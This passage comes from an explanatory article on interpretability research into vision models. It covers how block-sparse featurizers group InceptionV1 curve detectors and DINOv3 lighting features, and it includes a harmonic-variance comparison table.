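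Features at opposite ends of a tiled range are rarely active together and may have quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group features by their activity rather than their direction. They fit an Ising model, which gives a pair of features a positive coupling if they tend to be active together and a negative one if they tend to exclude each other. On artificial data made from known shapes, the groups of strongly coupled features matched those shapes. In real networks, some features belong to more than one range, so Bhalla and colleagues consider regrouping after training unreliable.

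Tiling also helps explain why autoencoders trained from different random starts often learn different features. Several sets of tiles can cover the same circle equally well, so the number of "missing" curve detectors is not a fixed property of InceptionV1.

### One feature for all the curves

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, avoid the regrouping by changing what counts as a feature. Their block-sparse featurizers replace single directions with blocks of several directions. The approximation becomes

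$$x\approx\sum_{g\in S}z_gD_g$$

where the rows of $D_g$ are the directions in block $g$, and the list $z_g$ gives their strengths, which may be negative. In two of their three designs, the set $S$ contains a fixed number of blocks, those with the largest $\lVert z_g\rVert$. The length of $z_g$ measures how strongly the pattern is present, and its direction indicates which version of the pattern it is.

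In the two-neuron example, one block with two directions can represent a curve at any angle. It always counts as one active block, so training does not favor dividing the circle into ever smaller pieces.

Fel and colleagues first tested their designs on artificial mixtures of circles, spheres and other shapes. Their blocks recovered 93–97% of the variation in each shape, compared with 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This test favours blocks, because they generated the data with the same structure that the method assumes. In a fairer test, on the curve detectors of InceptionV1, a single block of 16 directions was active for drawn curves at every orientation, while each neuron or ordinary feature covered only a narrow range.

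To find out how this block represents the angle $\theta$ of a curve, they then split its response into harmonics, waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on as the curve makes a full turn. The second harmonic is unchanged by a half turn and the third by a turn of 120 degrees. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, an article about the same work, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe the harmonics as symmetries that the model has learned.

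The measurements also fit a simpler account. Suppose the layer contains any number of identical curve detectors at different angles, each with a bell-shaped response whose standard deviation is $\sigma$ (in radians). The share of the variance in harmonic $\omega$ is then proportional to

$$e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2}$$

The last row of the table gives these shares for $\sigma=20$ degrees, a width chosen to fit the data. That row is unpublished analysis. The other rows come from Fel and colleagues.

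| Share of variance in harmonic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1's own response | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| The curve block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| First harmonic plus random noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Identical bell-shaped detectors | 43% | 30% | 16% | 7% |

Fel and colleagues used the third row to check that the higher harmonics were not noise, and these harmonics clearly are not. But rotated copies of one bell-shaped detector, which have no additional symmetry, produce nearly the same shares as InceptionV1. The higher harmonics may therefore show only that each detector responds to a fairly narrow range of angles.

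Fel and colleagues also conclude that certain curve neurons, whose responses repeat after 180 degrees, respond to the second harmonic. To test this, one could remove that harmonic from the activations and check whether those neurons lose their second peak.

### Families in newer vision models

Blocks can also find families that rotating the image would not reveal. Fel and colleagues trained featurizers on DINOv3, a large image model that learned without labels. Blocks with room for 16 directions used only about three on average, which suggests that most features vary in a few ways.

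Fel and colleagues rendered 12 three-dimensional models while moving the sun around and above them. One block tracked how much sunlight fell on an object, another tracked the amount of shadow, and both responded to every object. Nothing in a group crosscoder's training on rotated photographs would lead it to group different lighting conditions together.

To find these two blocks, Fel and colleagues ranked all the blocks by how closely their activity followed the sun's known position, so the method did not identify the lighting by itself. Identifying the curve block likewise required drawn curves at known angles. A block also describes only the activations. Researchers would still have to compare the kernels that feed into it to find out whether the network computes the different versions in the block with copies of the same weights.
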